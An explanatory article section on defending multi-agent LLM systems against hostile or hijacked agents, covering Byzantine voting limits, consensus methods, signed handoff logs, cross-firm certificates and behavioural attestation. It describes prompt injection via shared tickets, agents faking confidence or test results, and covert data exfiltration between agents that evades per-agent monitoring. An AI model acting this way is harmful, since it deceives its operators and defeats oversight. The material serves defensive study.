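The company could ask several testing agents for a verdict instead of relying on one. Computer scientists have studied this kind of group since 1982, when Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the Byzantine generals problem. A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, which includes telling different members different things. Byzantine fault tolerance is a group's ability to reach a common decision despite such members.

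Classical agreement needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f hostile ones. The reason is a counting argument:

1. With n agents in total, up to f may stay silent. An honest agent therefore has to be able to decide after hearing from only n − f of them.
2. Two honest agents may hear from different sets of that size. The two sets have at least n − 2f members in common.
3. If all the common members are hostile, they can tell one honest agent "pass" and the other "fail", and the two may reach opposite decisions. To prevent this, at least one common member must be honest.
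4. So n − 2f must be greater than f, which means that n must be greater than 3f.

If two of seven agents are hostile, an honest agent decides after hearing from five. Any two sets of five share at least three members, and at most two of those are hostile, so at least one is honest. If three of the seven are hostile, an honest agent has to decide after hearing from four, and two sets of four may share only one member, who could be hostile. Seven agents can therefore tolerate two hostile ones, but tolerating three takes ten agents. *SoK* also uses the case of three hostile agents out of seven to show where the guarantee no longer holds. The limit applies when messages can be delayed unpredictably, as calls to a model over the internet often are, or when agents can't sign what they send.

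The company's task is easier if it collects the verdicts itself. Hostile agents then can't report different verdicts to different members, and four honest verdicts outvote three false ones. But this requires a vote counter that everyone trusts, which groups without a central coordinator don't have. It also requires the four honest agents to give the same answer.

The limit also assumes that someone knows how many agents there are. *SoK* points out that in open systems, or where agents can create other agents, the hostile share can change during a task. An attacker who can register five more testing agents doesn't have to corrupt any existing ones.

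### Copies of one model fail together

Voting helps most when agents make mistakes independently. Suppose each of seven testing agents wrongly approves one faulty patch in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will approve only about 0.3 per cent of faulty patches. If all seven are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority will approve 10 per cent, no better than a single agent.

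Real copies fall between these extremes, but they share training data, blind spots and any backdoor. If they also read the same poisoned document, an injection that works on one will probably work on most of the others. In the counting argument, f can then jump from zero to seven. *SoK* makes the general point that agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is when agents share models, prompts or sources.

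Using different models for the agents should help. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tried a prompt injection on five models, all small or fairly old. It worked every time on two, while another resisted it in 93 per cent of trials. A mixed group would still share some weaknesses, and its members might all read the same ticket containing an injection.

### Counting votes when every answer is different

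Classical protocols check whether values match, which works for a vote on whether the tests pass but not for a vote on free text. If five honest coding agents and two hostile ones each write a patch for the date bug, the five honest patches will probably all differ. The two hostile agents can submit the same patch, giving it more votes than any other.

The company could group patches by what they do instead of how they are written, for example by running the same tests on each. This is only as reliable as the tests, and the harmful login fix from the stranger's bug report would pass ordinary tests. A model could judge which patches are equivalent, but a hostile agent could write its patch, or the comments in it, to influence that model.

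### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, designed a method for questions that have one correct answer. They call it Self-Anchored Consensus, and it has no central coordinator:

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours in the network.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer itself and ignores any confidence that the neighbour claims.
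4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed number F.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

In the experiments the agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for six rounds. With seven agents, this takes 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a simple vote.

The 3f + 1 limit doesn't apply when Lee and colleagues set F to three in groups of seven, because their method doesn't promise that honest agents will all reach the same decision. It ensures that the answers an agent keeps score at least as high, in that agent's own judgement, as the worst answer from a reliable agent. A convincing wrong answer can pass this filter. The network also has to be connected well enough that each agent still has answers to read after discarding three, and that the group doesn't split into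 isolated parts.

F covers weak agents as well as hostile ones. Most groups had one hostile agent and two honest agents running a weaker model. Only two tests used three hostile agents.

The researchers compared their method with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on each agent's self-reported confidence. The table gives the share of questions on which most of the honest agents ended with the right answer. The ranges cover different network layouts.

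| Test | Hostile agents out of seven | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from the MATH benchmark | 1 | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 1 | 0% | 77–83% |
| 30 problems from MATH | 3 | 50–60% | 83–93% |
| HMMT 2025, another competition, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

The hostile agents always claimed complete confidence, an attack aimed at CP-WBFT. The comparison is good evidence against trusting self-reported confidence, which a hostile agent can set to any value, but weaker evidence for the new method. On HMMT, the GPT-5.6 Sol agents got every problem right before exchanging messages and 93 per cent afterwards, so they would have done better working alone. Weaker agents gained more. In a test with small open models on a larger set of MATH problems, the weak agents' accuracy rose from about 43 per cent to between 55 and 60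 per cent.

The attack was also simple, since the hostile agents only repeated wrong answers from a weaker model and never argued for them. Each honest agent reads its neighbours' answers to score them, so a hostile neighbour's answer is an obvious place for a prompt injection. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of hostile behaviour and no tasks that involve tools.

### A signed record of each handoff

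A group that can't reliably outvote a hostile member may still be able to identify it afterwards. Laws and colleagues designed a record for this purpose. The user signs the task, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it. Each agent then adds a signed message containing its result, the remaining work, the next agent's name and a hash of the previous message. If an agent later alters or removes someone else's message, the hashes or signatures no longer match. Creating and checking the signatures takes negligible time compared with the model calls.

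The next agent in the chain can catch tampering immediately and reject the message. This stops an altered task from spreading, though the task may miss its deadline. The record can't always show who was at fault. If an agent receives a message with a bad signature, either the sender sent it that way or the receiver is lying, so the auditor has to suspect both. When work is dropped, the auditor collects the longest record that any agent holds and likewise suspects two agents, the last sender and the agent that should have received the task next.

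Many attacks leave every signature valid. For these, the auditor gives a language model a readable version of the record and asks which agent was hostile. Averaged over all 13 attacks, the hostile agent was among the suspects 98 per cent of the time. For four kinds of tampering, the auditor always named two suspects. It did worst on false intermediate results, where it named the right agent 83 per cent of the time.

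The auditor achieved these figures with the help of instructions stating that an attack had taken place, and its design assumes that people call it only when they already suspect a problem. The experiments therefore don't show how often it would accuse an honest agent after an ordinary mistake. They also exclude hostile agents that work together and could vouch for each other.

The signed record would prove to the company that the testing agent reported 338 passes, but not that it ran the tests.

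### Identity between two firms

A signature is useful only if the company checking it knows whose key made it. An administrator can keep a list of the keys held by a company's own agents, but companies that work together also need a way to recognise each other's agents without managing them. Nguyen and Husain's ATI uses certificates for this, much as websites do, but with no single authority over all the companies.

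Suppose the coding agent sends its patch to the testing firm under this scheme:

1. The two firms have already exchanged the public keys of their own certificate authorities.
2. The coding agent signs its request and attaches a certificate from the company's authority.
3. The testing firm checks the signature and the certificate. The authority may vouch only for its own firm's agents, and the certificate must not have expired or been revoked.
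4. The testing firm compares a signed report of the coding agent's model, tools and system prompt with the configuration that the company's authority approved.
5. While its own agent works on the request, a policy check examines each tool call. A request from another organisation may read data, for example, but not change it.
6. The testing firm records each permitted action in a signed log, in which every entry includes a hash of the one before.

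The log stores the tools' arguments only as hashes, so the firms could share it after a dispute without revealing the arguments. Someone could still delete the latest entries undetected, because nothing records how long the log should be. This would be harder if each firm regularly sent the other the newest hash.

The researchers tested 14 attacks on five models, with five wordings and three repetitions of each. For the 11 attacks that they ran in every configuration, the checks raised the share stopped from 40 to 80 per cent. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks took about 0.17 milliseconds per request. The average hides large differences between attacks:

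| Attack | Stopped without the checks | Stopped with them |
|---|---|---|
| Request with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Agent's model secretly replaced | 0% | 100% |
| Agent's system prompt edited | 27% | 100% |
| One firm tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Two authorised agents combine private data | 31% | 32% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |

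Step 4, in which one firm checks what the other's agent is running, is the most novel and least tested part of ATI. The experiments ran in a single program and checked the agent that first received each request, not the agent in another firm that sent it. The released software checks the sender, but the sender's host writes the report, so the firms would need hardware attestation to rule out a false report.

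### Limited delegation

When the company hands work to the testing agent, it should also limit what the agent may do on its behalf. The usual method is a signed token that lists the permitted actions and an expiry time. For example, the company might give the testing agent permission to read one commit for an hour. If the testing agent passes part of the job to a third firm, that firm's token should allow no more than the testing agent's does.

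Nguyen and Husain left such tokens out of their experiments because a single monitor could see every call and trace it to its origin. Two separate firms have no shared monitor, so they would need the tokens. *SoK* describes work on delegation through several agents as a first step. It is still hard to preserve the purpose of a request after several agents have summarised and rephrased it, or to withdraw authority already passed on.

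A token with narrow permissions would limit what a hostile testing agent could take directly, but it would not protect against the message that asked the coding agent to run a command, because the coding agent acted with its own authority.

### The right agent, following the wrong instructions

Identity checks let the company refuse strangers, trace a message to the firm responsible and cut off a compromised partner. They would also stop an attacker from registering five extra testing agents under false names. A group can't apply any limit on hostile members without identity checks.

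Like attestation, they don't detect hijacking. The testing agent kept its key, certificate and configuration when the malicious package took it over, so it would still pass. This is why the result for prompt injection barely changed, from 51 to 52 per cent. Nguyen and Husain treat hidden instructions as a separate problem. They also found no rule that could block two authorised agents from combining private data without also blocking honest cooperation, so their log marks such cases for a person to review.

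Another design from November 2026 addresses the threat of a hijacked agent with valid credentials. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built AEGIS, a system for computing clusters that is unrelated to the router of the same name. It attests the agent's behaviour instead of its code. Each agent gets a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data that its task requires. Software on each machine records the agent's system calls and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. If the agent goes outside its profile, the verifier can slow it down, remove its access to shared files, suspend it or end its job.

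The verifier also compares agents. A hijacked agent might leave secret data in a shared folder for a second agent to collect and send out in its requests to a model. Each agent could look normal on its own. AEGIS raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, unless their profiles permit the exchange. An alternative that analysed each agent separately missed all four attacks in the study.

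AEGIS detected all four attacks in each of three trials, with a typical delay of half a second, and raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows. The test was small, and the researchers wrote both the attacks and the profiles. Before detection, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That is very little of a scientific dataset, but it is enough to hold a repository token, which can be as short as 40 characters. AEGIS would detect the theft of such a token too late to prevent it, though the company would then know to replace the token.

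The design works because one operator controls every machine in the cluster and trusts the software that collects the records. The company and the testing firm have no such operator. The testing firm could monitor its own agent and promise to report violations, but it probably wouldn't let a customer record its system calls, and a dishonest firm could falsify the reports. More simply, the company can rerun a random sample of the tests on its own machine. This won't catch every false report, but the testing agent can't predict which results the company will check.
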